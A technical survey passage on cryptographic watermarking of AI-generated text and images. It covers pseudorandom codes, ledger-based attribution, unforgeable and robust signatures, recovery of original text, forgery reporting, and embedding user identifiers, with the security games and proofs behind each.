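3. Encode the longer message (r, m, R₂) with the original code, using R₁ wherever the encoder would use random bits.

The new decoder runs the original one to obtain r, m and R₂. It then recomputes F(r, m) and checks that the second half matches R₂. If so, it re-encodes (r, m, R₂) with R₁, which reproduces the original codeword, and counts the positions where the submitted string differs. It outputs m if there are at most δn differences, and ⊥ otherwise. For example, if the original code can recover a message from 2,300 errors and the limit is 2,000, the new decoder outputs ⊥ for a string with 2,100 errors even though it can recover the message.

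The string R₂ is an *authentication tag*. An adversary without the key of F can make the decoder accept a pair (r, m) that the encoder never used only by guessing the tag, which succeeds with probability about 2^(−λ). The seed keeps the codewords unpredictable, and two encodings of the same message use different seeds except with negligible probability, so their codewords look unrelated.

The proof is a hybrid argument over the decoding queries. After replacing F by a truly random function, it switches the answers one at a time from the real decoder to the ideal challenger's rule. When the proof reaches the i-th query, all earlier answers already come from the list, so the adversary could have worked them out alone. There are then two cases:

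- If the submitted string is within δn of a codeword on the list, adaptive robustness guarantees that the real decoder recovers its message. The version of adaptive robustness without a decoding oracle is enough, because the earlier answers gave the adversary nothing.
- If the string is far from every codeword on the list, the real decoder can find a valid tag only for a seed and message that the encoder has used. It then recomputes a codeword from the list, finds it too far away and outputs ⊥.

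Once all the answers come from the list, the game no longer uses the decoding key. The proof can then use pseudorandomness to replace the codewords with random strings, which gives the ideal game.

The construction needs messages long enough to hold a seed and a tag, but the adaptively robust code of Alrabiah and colleagues carries only one bit. To extend it, they encode a random λ-bit string s one bit at a time, use s to generate a long pseudorandom mask, and append the masked message, protected by an ordinary error-correcting code. A secret permutation then shuffles all the bits. Without the permutation, an adversary could concentrate its errors on one of the short codewords. If λ = 128 and the masked message is as long as all 128 codewords together, scrambling one codeword would change only about 0.2% of all the bits, but the decoder would lose a bit of s and could not recover the mask.

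The result is an ideal PRC for every δ below 1/4 under the subexponential LPN assumption, with codewords only a constant factor longer than the messages. The transformation adds no assumption, because PRFs exist if PRCs do. The construction cannot reach the limit of 1/2 for zero-bit PRCs, because it puts a seed in every codeword, which turns a zero-bit code into one with many messages. Alrabiah and colleagues leave open whether a zero-bit PRC can have ideal security for δ of 1/4 or more.

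### When the encoding key is public

If the adversary holds the encoding key, the ideal game no longer matches the real one. The adversary can create a codeword privately and submit it for decoding. The real decoder returns the encoded message, but the ideal challenger returns ⊥ because the codeword is not on its list.

Alrabiah and colleagues therefore define *CCA security*, for "chosen codeword attack", after the *chosen ciphertext attack* on encryption. The adversary receives the encoding key in both games. In one game, the challenger uses the real algorithms. In the other, it answers encoding queries with random strings. When asked to decode a string within δn of one of these, it returns the recorded message, and it runs the real decoder on everything else. They avoid the word "ideal" because this second system still contains the real decoder. With δ = 0, the definition reduces to a standard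 one for encryption schemes whose ciphertexts look random.

The construction is almost the same as before, but F can no longer be a PRF because everyone who encodes needs to compute it. F is instead a public hash function, which the proof models as a random oracle. To make a string that the decoder accepts, the adversary must have sent the seed and message to the oracle, since otherwise it would have to guess the tag. The challenger sees these queries, so it can answer decoding queries without the decoding key by re-encoding each seed and message and comparing the results with the submitted string.

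This step is why the public-key version of adaptive robustness lets the adversary choose the encoder's random bits. An adversary can try many seeds until one hashes to random bits it likes. The step also depends heavily on the random oracle model, because nobody can observe which inputs an attacker feeds to SHA-256 on its own computer.

The guarantee also covers far fewer errors. A permutation that everyone knows cannot stop the adversary from concentrating its errors, so Alrabiah and colleagues instead protect the string s with an error-correcting code before encoding its bits separately. The encoding of s fills half of the codeword. Suppose the single-bit code tolerates an error rate β and the ordinary codes tolerate α, both below 1/4. To destroy s, the adversary must spoil more than a fraction α of the short codewords, and spoiling one takes errors in more than a fraction β of its bits.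 The adversary therefore needs errors in more than a fraction αβ of that half, or αβ/2 of the whole codeword. This threshold is below 1/32, or about 3%, compared with 25% for ideal PRCs. They did not try to minimise this loss.

A 3% allowance is very small for watermarks. In a text made up only of coin flips and fully determined bits, embedding alone would use it up unless more than 15 out of 16 bits were coin flips.

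### A ledger as the ideal system

An ideal PRC specifies how a code should behave on random strings. Song and Shahabi extend the idea to text from any language model. Their *ledger* is a record of every prompt and response, and the provider can add entries but not remove them. An *attribution function* Attr_t returns yes if a text counts as the provider's and no otherwise. Its output depends only on the text, the ledger at time t, the model and an explicit rule.

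The rule combines a *selection rule*, which decides which passages of each response count, with a closeness predicate, which adds all texts near those passages. The selection rule must decide on each passage as soon as the model completes it, and later text cannot revoke that decision.

The rule cannot select everything, because a user could then ask the model to copy a page of *The Hobbit* and make that page attributable to the provider. Song and Shahabi require that any text written before the ledger begins has only a negligible chance of becoming attributable, even if an adversary who knows the text chooses all the prompts. Selecting only passages with at least α bits of empirical entropy is enough, if α grows faster than log λ. At any position in a response, either the model writes the given text with probability at most 2^(−α) or the rule rejects it. Over T positions, the chance that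 the text becomes attributable is at most T · 2^(−α). With α = 100 and about a trillion positions (2⁴⁰), this bound is 2⁻⁶⁰. A rule that selects passages the model writes with noticeable probability fails the requirement, because a user can resend the same prompt until the model writes one of them.

A provider could run this system by storing everything. Besides the privacy problem that Aaronson raised, Song and Shahabi note that some business services promise to keep no records, and that public checking would require sharing the ledger as it grows. A watermark replaces the ledger by a short key that the provider draws before the first prompt. The scheme is *faithful* if, for every PPT adversary that can query Wat and Ver and outputs a text z at time s,

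Pr[Ver(z) ≠ Attr_s(z)] ≤ negl(λ).

Texts on which Ver and the ledger disagree may exist, but no efficient user can find one, except with negligible probability.

Faithfulness also removes the problem with the detection oracle, because it means that replacing Ver with Attr changes almost nothing. The adversary can compute Attr itself, since it knows the rule, the model and its own conversations. It therefore needs no oracle, and is in the ordinary undetectability game.

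### What counts as an error

Suppose that a model writes random bits in blocks of eight, that the selection rule selects whole blocks, and that the closeness predicate allows one changed bit. The ledger contains two responses:

- Response 1: 01101001 11100010
- Response 2: 10100111

| Text submitted | Relation to the ledger | Attr | If Ver disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01101011 | one bit away from the first block | yes | false negative |
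| 01101111 | two bits away from the first block, further from the others | no | false positive |
| 10011110 | second half of the first block and first half of the second | no | false positive |
| 10100111 | identical to the block in response 2 | yes | false negative |

Earlier definitions become special cases that differ in what the adversary may do. A scheme is adaptively robust if no efficient adversary can find a false negative. The one-response version allows the adversary only one query to Wat. Soundness in the sense of Christ, Gunn and Zamir means that an adversary who has never interacted with Wat cannot find a false positive.

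Faithfulness extends that last guarantee to people who use the model. For example, if an honest user thoroughly rewrites a response and the rule does not attribute the new text to the provider, the user can expect Ver not to flag it.

The text 10011110 exactly copies eight consecutive bits, but a faithful Ver would not flag it, because it does not start where a block starts. For longer texts, Song and Shahabi suggest checking every window of block length, which would find any complete block inside a copied passage. An explicit rule lets people notice such cases and argue about whether the rule is reasonable before anyone builds a detector.

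### A fixed key and a growing ledger

The ledger changes over time, but the key does not. If a user submits 10100111 before and after the model writes response 2, Attr returns no the first time and yes the second. Ver must return the same answer both times, so one of its answers is wrong. A faithful scheme can exist only if users cannot predict which texts will become attributable. With blocks of eight bits and a tolerance of one bit, a new random block matches a given text with probability 9/256, or 3.5%. With blocks of 1,000 bits and a tolerance of 200, the probability is below 2⁻²⁷⁷.

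Longer blocks are not enough if users can watch the text appear bit by bit. Suppose the predicate allows no changes, and a user has seen 999 bits of a 1,000-bit block. The user guesses the last bit and submits the completed block at once. Attr returns no because the block does not exist yet, but with probability 1/2 the guess is right, and Attr returns yes for the same text a moment later. Song and Shahabi show that a similar attack works against any selection rule that ever selects anything. They therefore consider only texts that users submit at block boundaries. Many chatbots display responses as they generate them, so the guarantee does not cover everything an ordinary user could do.

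With this restriction, a zero-bit ideal PRC is an undetectable and faithful watermark for the model that outputs uniformly random bits. Each block of the response is a codeword, and Ver flags any text that decodes.

### Ordinary language models

Real models do not produce uniform bits, so embedding a codeword in their text introduces errors. If the model gives the j-th bit a probability pⱼ of being 1, that bit differs from the codeword with probability |1/2 − pⱼ|. The sum of these probabilities over a block is the expected number of embedding errors, which Song and Shahabi call the block's *predictive potential*. Their selection rule for general models allows only blocks where this sum is low enough.

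Suppose blocks have 1,000 bits and the ideal PRC tolerates 240 errors. The designer might reserve 100 of those errors for embedding, leaving 140 for editors. Attr then returns yes for texts within 140 changes of a selected block. Song and Shahabi prove that the resulting scheme is undetectable and that no efficient adversary can find a false negative.

It is not faithful, however, because it has false positives. If a user asks for random bits, the response is identical to the codeword and the 100 reserved errors remain unused. A copy with 190 changed bits is still within 240 of the codeword, so Ver flags it, but Attr rejects it because it is more than 140 changes from the response. The ideal PRC's sharp threshold does not help, since it applies to the distance from the codeword and attribution depends on the distance from the response. Ver can recompute the codeword, but without the prompt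 and the model's probabilities it cannot compute how far the response was from the codeword.

Song and Shahabi therefore propose a weaker goal with two attribution functions, one strict and one generous. Ver must flag everything that the strict function attributes and nothing that the generous one rejects. For texts in between, it may give either answer. In the example, if a response block has at most 100 embedding errors, any text that Ver flags because of that block's codeword is at most 340 changes from the block. A strict limit of 140 and a generous limit of 340 would describe Ver correctly for such blocks. The interval is wide, but a random string would be about 500 changes from the block.

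The guarantee against false negatives is also limited, because the selection rule leaves out most ordinary text. An ideal PRC needs an embedding error rate below 25%, so if every bit is either a coin flip or determined, more than half must be coin flips. If only one bit in ten is a coin flip, as in the previous section's example, no block qualifies, Attr always returns no, and the theorem gives no detection guarantee. An ideal zero-bit PRC for larger δ would help here, so the open question of Alrabiah and colleagues has some practical importance.

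The constructions with ideal and CCA security handle only substitutions. Alrabiah and colleagues argue that this is enough for images, where the watermark sits in a fixed-length list of numbers. Watermarks for language models also need protection against insertions and deletions, and there the permuted code of Christ, Golowich and colleagues prevents only false negatives. They acknowledge that an attacker with the key might be able to put the watermark on any text. Song and Shahabi suggested in December 2025 that digital signatures that survive small changes could close this gap for substitutions, and Lin and colleagues constructed such signatures two months later.

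## Unforgeability and public verification

A detector that flags a text attributes it to a provider. Someone may want a false attribution, for example to make it appear that a company produced a threat or that a genuine witness statement was machine-written. Soundness does not prevent this, because it covers only text that is independent of the key. Song and Shahabi consider this condition too narrow.

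Most earlier definitions let an adversary study many responses before trying to remove the mark, but not before trying to cause a false alarm. Lin and colleagues correct this imbalance with a property they call *unforgeability*, adapted from digital signatures. Fairoze and colleagues had already adapted it in a more limited form.

### The signature game

A *digital signature scheme* consists of three algorithms. Gen outputs a secret key sk and a public key pk. Sign uses sk to compute a signature, typically a few hundred bits long, for a message. Ver takes pk, a message and a signature, and outputs yes or no. The forgery game is as follows:

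1. The challenger runs Gen and gives pk to the adversary.
2. The adversary chooses messages one after another and receives a signature for each.
3. The adversary outputs a message and a signature.

The adversary wins if it outputs a message and signature that Ver accepts, and it had not already obtained a signature on that message. The scheme is unforgeable if every PPT adversary wins with only negligible probability. Under *strong* unforgeability, the adversary also wins by producing a new signature on a previously signed message. Like PRFs, signature schemes exist if and only if one-way functions do.

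A PRF can also authenticate a message, but anyone who checks the result needs the key, and could have used it to produce the result themselves. Signatures use different keys for signing and checking, so a signature can convince a court. A provider could attach a signature to every response, but readers could delete it as easily as the random label described earlier, so a watermarking scheme has to hide the signature in the text.

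### The same game for watermarks

In the game of Lin and colleagues, Wat takes the place of Sign, and the adversary outputs a text alone. The definition needs a closeness predicate Φ and a passage length ℓ_uf:

1. The challenger runs Gen and keeps sk.
2. The adversary sends prompts to Wat and reads the responses, choosing each prompt after seeing the earlier responses.
3. In the *secret-key* form, the adversary can also submit texts to Ver. In the *public-key* form, it receives the verification key vk itself.
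4. The adversary outputs a text ζ.

The adversary wins if Ver flags ζ and no passage of ζ with length ℓ_uf is Φ-close to any part of a response the adversary received. For example, if ℓ_uf is 1,000 bits and Φ allows changes to 5% of them, a flagged essay is a forgery unless it contains a 1,000-bit passage within 50 changes of a passage from a response. The definition allows the rest of the essay to be unrelated to the responses because people quote generated text in their own writing.

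Unforgeability implies soundness for efficient adversaries, because an adversary that makes no queries and outputs a text fixed in advance wins whenever Ver flags that text. Together, unforgeability and robustness require Ver to flag an efficient adversary's text if and only if the text is close to something the adversary received, apart from small differences in the passage lengths.

A scheme with a single shared key can meet the secret-key definition of unforgeability, although anyone who holds the key can forge watermarks. The public-key definition also rules out forgery by the people who check texts. Neither definition restricts the provider, which can watermark any text. A flag is therefore evidence that the text came from the holder of sk, but it doesn't show that a language model composed it.

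Anyone with the public key vk can recognise the watermarked model, so Fairoze and colleagues withhold vk from the distinguisher in their version of the undetectability game.

### Signing the opening and hiding the signature

The scheme of Fairoze and colleagues writes a signature into the text that follows the signed passage. Gen outputs the signature keys and a random string r, which belongs to both the secret and the public key. The scheme uses three hash functions, H₁, H₂ and H₃, with r as part of every input. The proof treats them as random oracles. Wat proceeds as follows:

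1. It draws ℓ tokens t from the model in the usual way.
2. It computes H₁(t) and signs the result with sk.
3. It applies an error-correcting code to the signature, which gives a codeword of λ_c bits, and XORs the codeword with H₂(t).
4. For each of the resulting bits, it draws a group of ℓ tokens and applies H₃. If the hash equals the bit, it keeps the group. Otherwise it draws the group again.

To check a text, Ver tries every position as the start of t. It applies H₃ to each of the λ_c groups that follow, XORs the bits with H₂(t), decodes the result and checks the signature with pk. The XOR in step 3 is necessary because codewords have a recognisable structure. Users who do not know r cannot compute H₂(t), so the masked bits look random to them.

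This scheme tests a single bit at a time, unlike the simple redrawing scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir. Wat needs about two attempts per group, so it draws roughly twice as many tokens as it outputs. The false-alarm rate depends on the signature and doesn't affect the number of tokens drawn.

Redrawing leaves the distribution of a group unchanged only if half of the probability falls on groups that hash to 0 and half on groups that hash to 1. The scheme therefore needs the min-entropy assumption that no group of ℓ tokens ever has a probability above 2^(−α). The share of probability that hashes to 1 then has a standard deviation of at most 2^(−α/2)/2 around one half. For α = 20 this is 0.05 percentage points. For α = 2 it can be 25 percentage points, and a user could notice that some continuations are too common. The theorem bounds the distinguisher's advantage by exp(−Ω(α)), which is negligible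 only if α grows faster than log λ.

When a group has almost no entropy, Wat may never sample one with the right hash. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", nearly all the probability falls on "Rex", and if "Rex" hashes to the wrong bit, resampling could continue indefinitely. Wat therefore stops resampling after a fixed number of attempts and accepts the wrong bit, which the error-correcting code can repair.

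The detailed pseudocode seems to undermine this repair. In it, Wat hashes each group together with all earlier groups and the bits it tried to embed in them, but Ver uses the bits it reads from the text. If one bit differs, every later hash Ver computes would be unrelated to Wat's. The simpler version in the paper's overview, which Lin and colleagues adopt, avoids this problem by hashing each group separately.

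### What the signature certifies

Fairoze and colleagues define a forgery by a *non-overlap condition*. An adversary with the public key and any number of responses wins if Ver flags its text and the text shares no window of δ_s consecutive tokens with any response. They prove that no PPT adversary wins for δ_s = ℓ.

The proof turns a successful forger into an adversary against the signature scheme. This adversary runs the forger and simulates Wat for it, using its own signing oracle to obtain signatures. When the forger outputs a flagged text, the adversary runs Ver and extracts the signed hash and the signature. The ℓ tokens behind this hash never appeared together in any response to the forger, so the hash is almost certainly new, and the adversary has a valid signature on a message it never asked the oracle to sign.

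This guarantee is weaker than the paper's informal description, which says that a forged text must consist overwhelmingly of genuine tokens. The proof covers only the ℓ tokens that Wat signed, not the tokens that carry the signature. If the codeword has 328 bits, as in one configuration of the paper's implementation, the signed tokens make up 1/329 of the flagged passage. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a flagged text takes something from the provider, possibly very little. Fairoze and colleagues say that the construction can be adapted to any required overlap.

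If the signed opening is ℓ = 16 tokens long and each bit of the 328-bit signature takes another 16 tokens, the opening and signature together occupy 5,264 tokens. An excerpt may begin just after an opening, so the theorem guarantees detection only if twice that many consecutive tokens, 10,528, survive unchanged.

### The conflict with robustness

A signature on one message is not valid for a message that differs by even one bit. Signatures are designed this way, but this makes a watermark fragile, since changing any one of the 16 signed tokens above invalidates the signature.

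Unforgeability would contradict robustness if its definition allowed no changes to the provider's responses. Suppose that every flagged text that differs from those responses counted as a forgery. An adversary could request a response and change one word. If Ver flags the result, the adversary wins the forgery game. If it does not, the adversary wins the robustness game, since the text is still very close to a response.

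Some schemes resolve this by separating detection from attribution. Christ and Gunn's watermark has a robust detector and a *public attribution* procedure. The generation algorithm, Wat, signs the text as it produces it and embeds the signature in later text through a pseudorandom code. The adversary sees responses and the public attribution key, and wins if the procedure attributes to the model any text that the model did not output word for word. Edited text can therefore still be detected as watermarked without being publicly attributed to the model.

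*Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) makes a similar separation with a secret key. Its scheme embeds a hash of the prompt, or of the newest text, into the text that follows, so the key holder can detect the mark and check whether the text has changed. The adversary sees watermarked responses and wins if an altered text passes this check, or if it presents a genuine response as the answer to a prompt nobody sent.

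Lin and colleagues instead change the signature so that it tolerates small edits.

### Signatures that tolerate substitutions

A *robust signature* for a predicate Φ is valid for every message Φ-close to the one the provider signed, and for no others that an efficient adversary can find. The main tool is a *property-preserving hash*, a short summary h(y) of a text y. An algorithm Eval decides whether two texts are Φ-close from their summaries. Ordinary cryptographic hashes can't do this, since changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated output.

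Eval must also be correct on texts that an adversary chooses after seeing the description of h. Lin and colleagues illustrate why this matters with an image watermark by Fairoze and colleagues, which signs the output of a neural network meant to map similar images to similar values. Fairoze and colleagues found that one can efficiently construct pairs of images that look quite different but have similar values, which makes the unforgeability guarantee empty. With a property-preserving hash, finding such a pair would break a proved property.

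To sign y, the provider computes a summary h(y) and signs it with an ordinary strongly unforgeable scheme, which gives τ. The robust signature is σ = (h(y), τ). To check a text ζ against σ, the verifier tests whether τ is a valid signature on h(y) and uses Eval to test whether ζ is close to y.

If an adversary could produce a valid pair (ζ, σ) with ζ far from every message that the provider signed with σ, there would be two possibilities:

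- The provider never issued σ. The adversary has then forged an ordinary signature.
- The provider issued σ for a text y. Then ζ is far from y but Eval has accepted it, which breaks the security of the hash.

Both happen with only negligible probability.

For Hamming distance, the scheme can use a simpler summary, because the verifier has the full text ζ and doesn't need to compare two summaries. The summary consists of many parity checks of y and an ordinary hash of y. The verifier computes the same parity checks on ζ and XORs them with those of y, which gives the parity checks of the difference between the two texts. A decoding algorithm lists the few differences with at most δn changes that fit these parity checks. The verifier applies each one to ζ and keeps the result whose hash matches that of y. The hash only has to be *collision-resistant*, meaning that no PPT adversary can find two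 inputs with the same output. This gives robust signatures for any constant error rate δ below one half.

### Chains of signed blocks

Wat divides the text into blocks of n bits, signs each block with a robust signature and hides the signature in the next block. Any undetectable embedding method works if it tolerates the same kinds of changes as the signature. The first block carries random bits. Ver takes every stretch of 2n bits in a submitted text, decodes a signature from the second half and checks it against the first half.

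Lin and colleagues prove the following:

- **Robustness:** Ver flags a text if it contains two consecutive blocks that are Φ-close to two consecutive blocks of a response.
- **Unforgeability:** if Ver flags a text, it contains at least one block that is Φ-close to a block of a response.

There is a gap between these two statements, because Ver needs both blocks intact to read the signature, but the signature authenticates only the first block. An excerpt can start in the middle of a block, so Ver may need as many as 3n − 1 consecutive bits to find two complete blocks.

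Requiring Ver to find a chain of r blocks narrows the gap. Ver then certifies r − 1 of them, so for r = 10, 90% of the flagged stretch must be close to genuine text instead of half. The certified blocks must also be consecutive blocks of a single response. An adversary cannot assemble a chain from different responses, because a block close to a response block decodes to the signature embedded there, which is the signature of the preceding block. However, detection is then guaranteed only if ten consecutive blocks survive.

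The unforgeability guarantee is always public-key, even if the embedding method uses a secret decoding key. Someone with a leaked decoding key might be able to remove the watermark but still couldn't forge it.

Unforgeability also doesn't depend on the model's entropy or on the errors that embedding introduces, because the signature covers the response itself. An ideal pseudorandom code alone lacks this advantage.

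### Recovering the original text

A closeness predicate does not account for meaning. Suppose a response recommends 5 mg of a drug and someone changes this to 50 mg. The edited text is still very close to the response, so a robust Ver must flag it, and it doesn't count as a forgery in the unforgeability game, even though the provider would not want to be responsible for the new dose.

Lin and colleagues address this with *recoverability*. A recoverable scheme has an additional algorithm, Rec, which takes vk and a text and returns a list of passages or nothing. It has to meet two requirements against the same adversaries as before:

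- **Robust recovery:** if a sufficiently long passage of the text is close to a response, the list contains a passage of that response that is nearly as long.
- **Unforgeable recovery:** every passage on the list is long enough and comes word for word from a response that the adversary received and approximately copied.

In the example, Rec returns the original passage, and a reader can see that the dose was 5 mg. A teacher can likewise compare a student's essay with the passage the student started from. If several providers' models worked on a text in turn, each provider's key may recover an earlier stage. A scheme with only robust recovery could add invented passages to the list of recovered passages, so someone accused on the basis of a recovered passage also needs unforgeable recovery.

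Any property-preserving hash that decides exactly whether two strings differ in at most k positions, for k below half their length, lets one recover an unknown string y from its hash and a known text ζ close to y. Lin and colleagues prove this with a short search. The search flips the bits of ζ one after another until Eval rejects, then undoes the last flip, which leaves a string that differs from y in exactly k positions. It then flips each bit of this string separately. Eval accepts if the bit was wrong, because k − 1 differences remain, and rejects if it was correct, because there are now k + 1. Correcting all the wrong bits gives y.

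Users may not expect that public recovery could reveal text they have redacted. If someone replaces a name in a response with a row of X's of the same length and publishes the result, anyone with vk may be able to restore the name.

### What the parameters allow

The summary has to be long enough to identify the difference between the two texts. There are about 2^(H(δ)·n) ways to change at most δn of n bits, where H is the binary entropy function. The signature therefore needs at least about H(δ) bits for each bit of the block, and current efficient codes need more. For δ = 5%, the signature is at least about 29% as long as the block it signs.

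The next block has to carry this signature and survive the same edits. A code that corrects an error rate of e can carry at most about 1 − H(e) message bits per codeword bit. Even if every bit of text were a coin flip, so that embedding caused no errors, the signature would fit only for δ below about 11%. If embedding causes errors in 10% of the bits, the limit falls to about 6.6%. These are upper limits for the construction with equal-sized blocks, and actual codes would do worse.

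For the secret-key version, Lin and colleagues use ideal pseudorandom codes to tolerate a constant fraction of substitutions, but only if the model's output has very high entropy. The condition as stated cannot hold, because it requires more than two bits of min-entropy for each bit of text. It appears to come from applying a general bound outside its useful range. The proof only needs embedding errors to stay below a fraction ε of each block, where ε is less than the code's error tolerance. A model that never gave either value of a bit a probability above 0.6 would meet this requirement for any ε slightly above 0.1, but ordinary text would not, because most of its bits are almost certain. The watermark may go undetected in such text, but the unforgeability guarantee still holds.

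The public-key version uses the embedding method of Fairoze and colleagues and tolerates far fewer changes. Suppose a block has 200,000 bits, or roughly 12,000 GPT-4 tokens, and each group of 100 bits carries one embedded bit. With a code of rate one half, the block can carry about 1,000 bits. If the ordinary hash and signature take up 600 of these, 400 remain for parity checks. Correcting each changed bit takes about log₂ 200,000 ≈ 18 parity bits, so the scheme can correct about 22 changed bits, or two or three replaced tokens, per block. The first 100 bits of the block must not change.

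Neither version covers insertions or deletions. A deletion can make the block it falls in unrecognisable, but it need not affect other blocks, because Ver tries every starting position. Deletions scattered through a text, however, would leave no two consecutive blocks intact. Lin and colleagues believe robust signatures for edit distance are achievable if the predicate may give either answer at intermediate distances. A watermark would also need an embedding method that survives the same edits.

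### Restricting who can check, and reporting attempts

*Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (2024) describes an option between a secret verification key and a published one. The provider chooses a set of detectors, such as a few schools or publishers, and only they can recognise the watermark. The scheme builds on *designated-verifier signatures*, which convince only the recipients the signer has chosen. The adversary sees responses and public keys, and wins if a designated detector flags text that did not come from the provider. Because these signatures do not normally convince outsiders, which would be a drawback in court, the paper includes an optional feature that lets the provider claim a text as its own.

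In all these schemes, a failed forgery looks like ordinary unwatermarked content. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reject and Report* that a provider should also learn of the attempt, so that it can investigate the abuse or change its keys. Their scheme, Tripwire-WM, is for images. The image generators they study start from a list of random numbers, and undetectable image watermarks hide a pseudorandom codeword in the signs of these numbers. Anyone can approximately recover the numbers from a finished image and use them to generate a different image that carries the same watermark.

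Tripwire-WM writes a summary of the image's content into the sizes of the numbers, which the watermark leaves unused. Because the content depends on these numbers, the generator first produces a draft from the same signs, summarises the draft, and then generates the final image. The detector compares the stored summary with the image and returns one of four verdicts:

- *Watermarked*, if the watermark is present and the summary matches.
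- *Unwatermarked*, if there is no watermark.
- *Unverified*, if the watermark is present but the summary cannot be checked, usually because of heavy processing.
- *Forged*, if the watermark is present and the summary belongs to other content. Only this verdict alerts the provider.

| Scheme | What the adversary sees | What counts as a win |
|---|---|---|
| Fairoze and colleagues | responses and the public key | a flagged text that shares no run of ℓ tokens with any response |
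| Christ and Gunn, public attribution | responses and the public attribution key | text attributed to the model that it did not output word for word |
| *Let Watermarks Speak* | responses | an altered text or a false prompt that passes the integrity check |
| Lin and colleagues | responses and the verification key | a flagged text with no block close to a block of a response |
| Designated detectors | responses and public keys | a text not from the provider that a designated detector flags |
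| Wang and colleagues | watermarked images and possibly the model's weights, but not the detector | a forged image judged *Watermarked*, or failing that, one rejected without an alert |

In tests on images from a standard dataset, against a forger who used the provider's own model, Tripwire-WM rejected and reported every forgery that added the watermark to an existing picture. It accepted at most 1.8% of forgeries with newly generated content, while the strongest earlier scheme accepted up to 46.2%. It also accepted at least 99% of genuine images at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

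These are measured rates against particular attacks. Wang and colleagues prove that the scheme stays undetectable, but its resistance to forgery depends on a secret neural network that produces the summaries. They acknowledge that this secret has no computational guarantee. Their adversary also cannot query the detector, whereas Lin and colleagues' adversary holds the verification key.

Robust signatures could support a similar verdict for text. If the ordinary signature τ is valid but the text doesn't match the signed summary, the provider issued the signature for a different passage. An honest user who rewrote one block and left the next intact would produce the same result, so this verdict could show that the text had changed but not that anyone intended a forgery.

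## Embedding messages and tracing users: proofs that treat a watermark as a black box

An unforgeable watermark shows which provider a text came from, but not which customer requested it. *Enhancing Watermarked Language Models to Identify Users* (2024), the first version of the paper by Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, gives the example of spam. Detecting that a model wrote the spam does little to stop the spammer, but tracing it to an API token (the credential sent with a customer's requests) would let the provider cut off the spammer's access.

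A provider could give every user a separate watermarking key, but to trace a text it would then have to run Ver once per user, and each run adds a chance of a false alarm. With 100 million users, a scheme that hides a message in the text could instead hide a 27-bit user number. A multi-bit pseudorandom code can do this, but Cohen and colleagues wanted a method that works with any *zero-bit* scheme, meaning one whose Ver outputs only yes or no.

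Cohen and colleagues' proof is a *generic reduction*. The message-embedding scheme calls the algorithms of a zero-bit scheme without depending on how they work, and the proof uses only the zero-bit scheme's defined properties, such as soundness and undetectability. A better zero-bit scheme therefore gives a better message-embedding scheme without a new proof. Such reductions are routine elsewhere in cryptography, but Cohen and colleagues describe theirs as the first between watermarking schemes for language models.

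### Approximating enough blocks

Differences between robustness definitions had been an obstacle to black-box proofs. A robustness proof for a scheme that hides several bits in one text must show that enough of the watermark for each bit survives editing, and each paper defined "enough" using its own entropy condition and class of edits.

A text can also meet these conditions when neither of its halves does. The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir requires entropy proportional to the square root of a passage's length. Suppose a passage has exactly the required b bits, spread evenly. Each half then has b/2 bits but needs b/√2, or about 0.71b.

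Cohen and colleagues therefore count blocks instead of measuring entropy directly. A scheme is *AEB-robust* if Ver flags every text that "approximates enough blocks" of the model's output. The designer has to specify three things:

- **Blocks.** An efficient rule decides whether a passage, given the prompt and the text before it, is a block. No block may begin with a shorter block, so every response divides in only one way into consecutive blocks and a possible remainder.
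- **Approximates.** A closeness predicate decides whether a passage of the submitted text counts as a copy of a block.
- **Enough.** The robustness condition R_k outputs 1 if the submitted text contains copies of at least k blocks from the responses.

| | Christ, Gunn and Zamir | Christ and Gunn |
|---|---|---|
| Block | a passage of ℓ bits that has just reached (8/ln 2) · λ√ℓ bits of entropy | a passage that has just reached enough entropy to hold a readable codeword, a constant fraction of its length plus a multiple of the codeword length |
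| Approximates | identical | different in at most a small constant fraction of positions |
| Enough | one block | one block |

Wat applies the block rule as it writes, and Ver never needs to know where the blocks are.

### Two keys for every bit

Let Gen₀, Wat₀ and Ver₀ be a zero-bit scheme that is undetectable, sound and adaptively robust for R₁, so that one surviving block is enough for detection. From here on, L is the number of bits in the message, not the length of the text. The new Gen runs Gen₀ 2L times and obtains two keys for each position i in the message, K(i, 0) and K(i, 1). To embed a message m, the new Wat works as follows:

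1. It draws a random position i between 1 and L.
2. It runs Wat₀ with the key K(i, mᵢ), where mᵢ is the i-th bit of m. The prompt consists of the user's prompt and the response so far.
3. It stops Wat₀ at the end of the first block, appends the block to the response and returns to step 1, until the response ends.

The new scheme also has an algorithm, Extract, that runs Ver₀ on the submitted text with each of the 2L keys. If only K(i, 0) flags the text, the i-th bit is 0, and if only K(i, 1) does, it is 1. If neither does, Extract returns a blank for that bit.

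For the message 011, Wat uses only the keys K(1, 0), K(2, 1) and K(3, 1). A response might contain these six blocks:

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position drawn | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Key | K(2, 1) | K(3, 1) | K(3, 1) | K(1, 0) | K(2, 1) | K(1, 0) |

Someone who keeps only blocks 2, 4 and 5 has one block for each position, so Extract recovers 011. If they keep blocks 1, 2, 3 and 5 instead, they have no block for position 1, and Extract returns a blank followed by 11.

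The order of the positions has to be random. If Wat cycled through positions 1, 2 and 3, an editor could erase the first bit by deleting every third block, starting with the first.

### Where the proof needs undetectability

Suppose an adversary sends many prompts, receives responses that all carry m, and then submits a text that approximates at least k blocks. Extract can fail to return m in three ways.

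**An unused key flags the text.** Wat never used K(1, 1), K(2, 0) or K(3, 0) in the example, so the adversary's text is independent of them. By soundness, each flags it with negligible probability.

**A block survives but detection with its key fails.** An adversary that causes this can be used to break the robustness of the zero-bit scheme. We guess the position i, draw the other keys ourselves, and use the zero-bit scheme's oracle for the blocks at position i. Guessing i reduces the chance of success by at most a factor of L.

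Robustness does not rule out the case where no block survives for some position, because the adversary chooses which blocks to keep. The proof has to show that this choice does not depend on the positions that Wat drew.

Undetectability provides this through a chain of games. Game 0 is the real scheme. Each later game replaces Wat₀ under one more key by the original model, until after L steps the model writes every block. In the final game, the positions have no effect on the text, so the challenger can draw them after the adversary has submitted its text. A given position is then missing from k surviving blocks with probability (1 − 1/L)^k, which is at most e^(−k/L). Adding this up over all L positions gives

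Pr[some position is missing] ≤ L · e^(−k/L).

For k = L(ln L + λ), this is e^(−λ).

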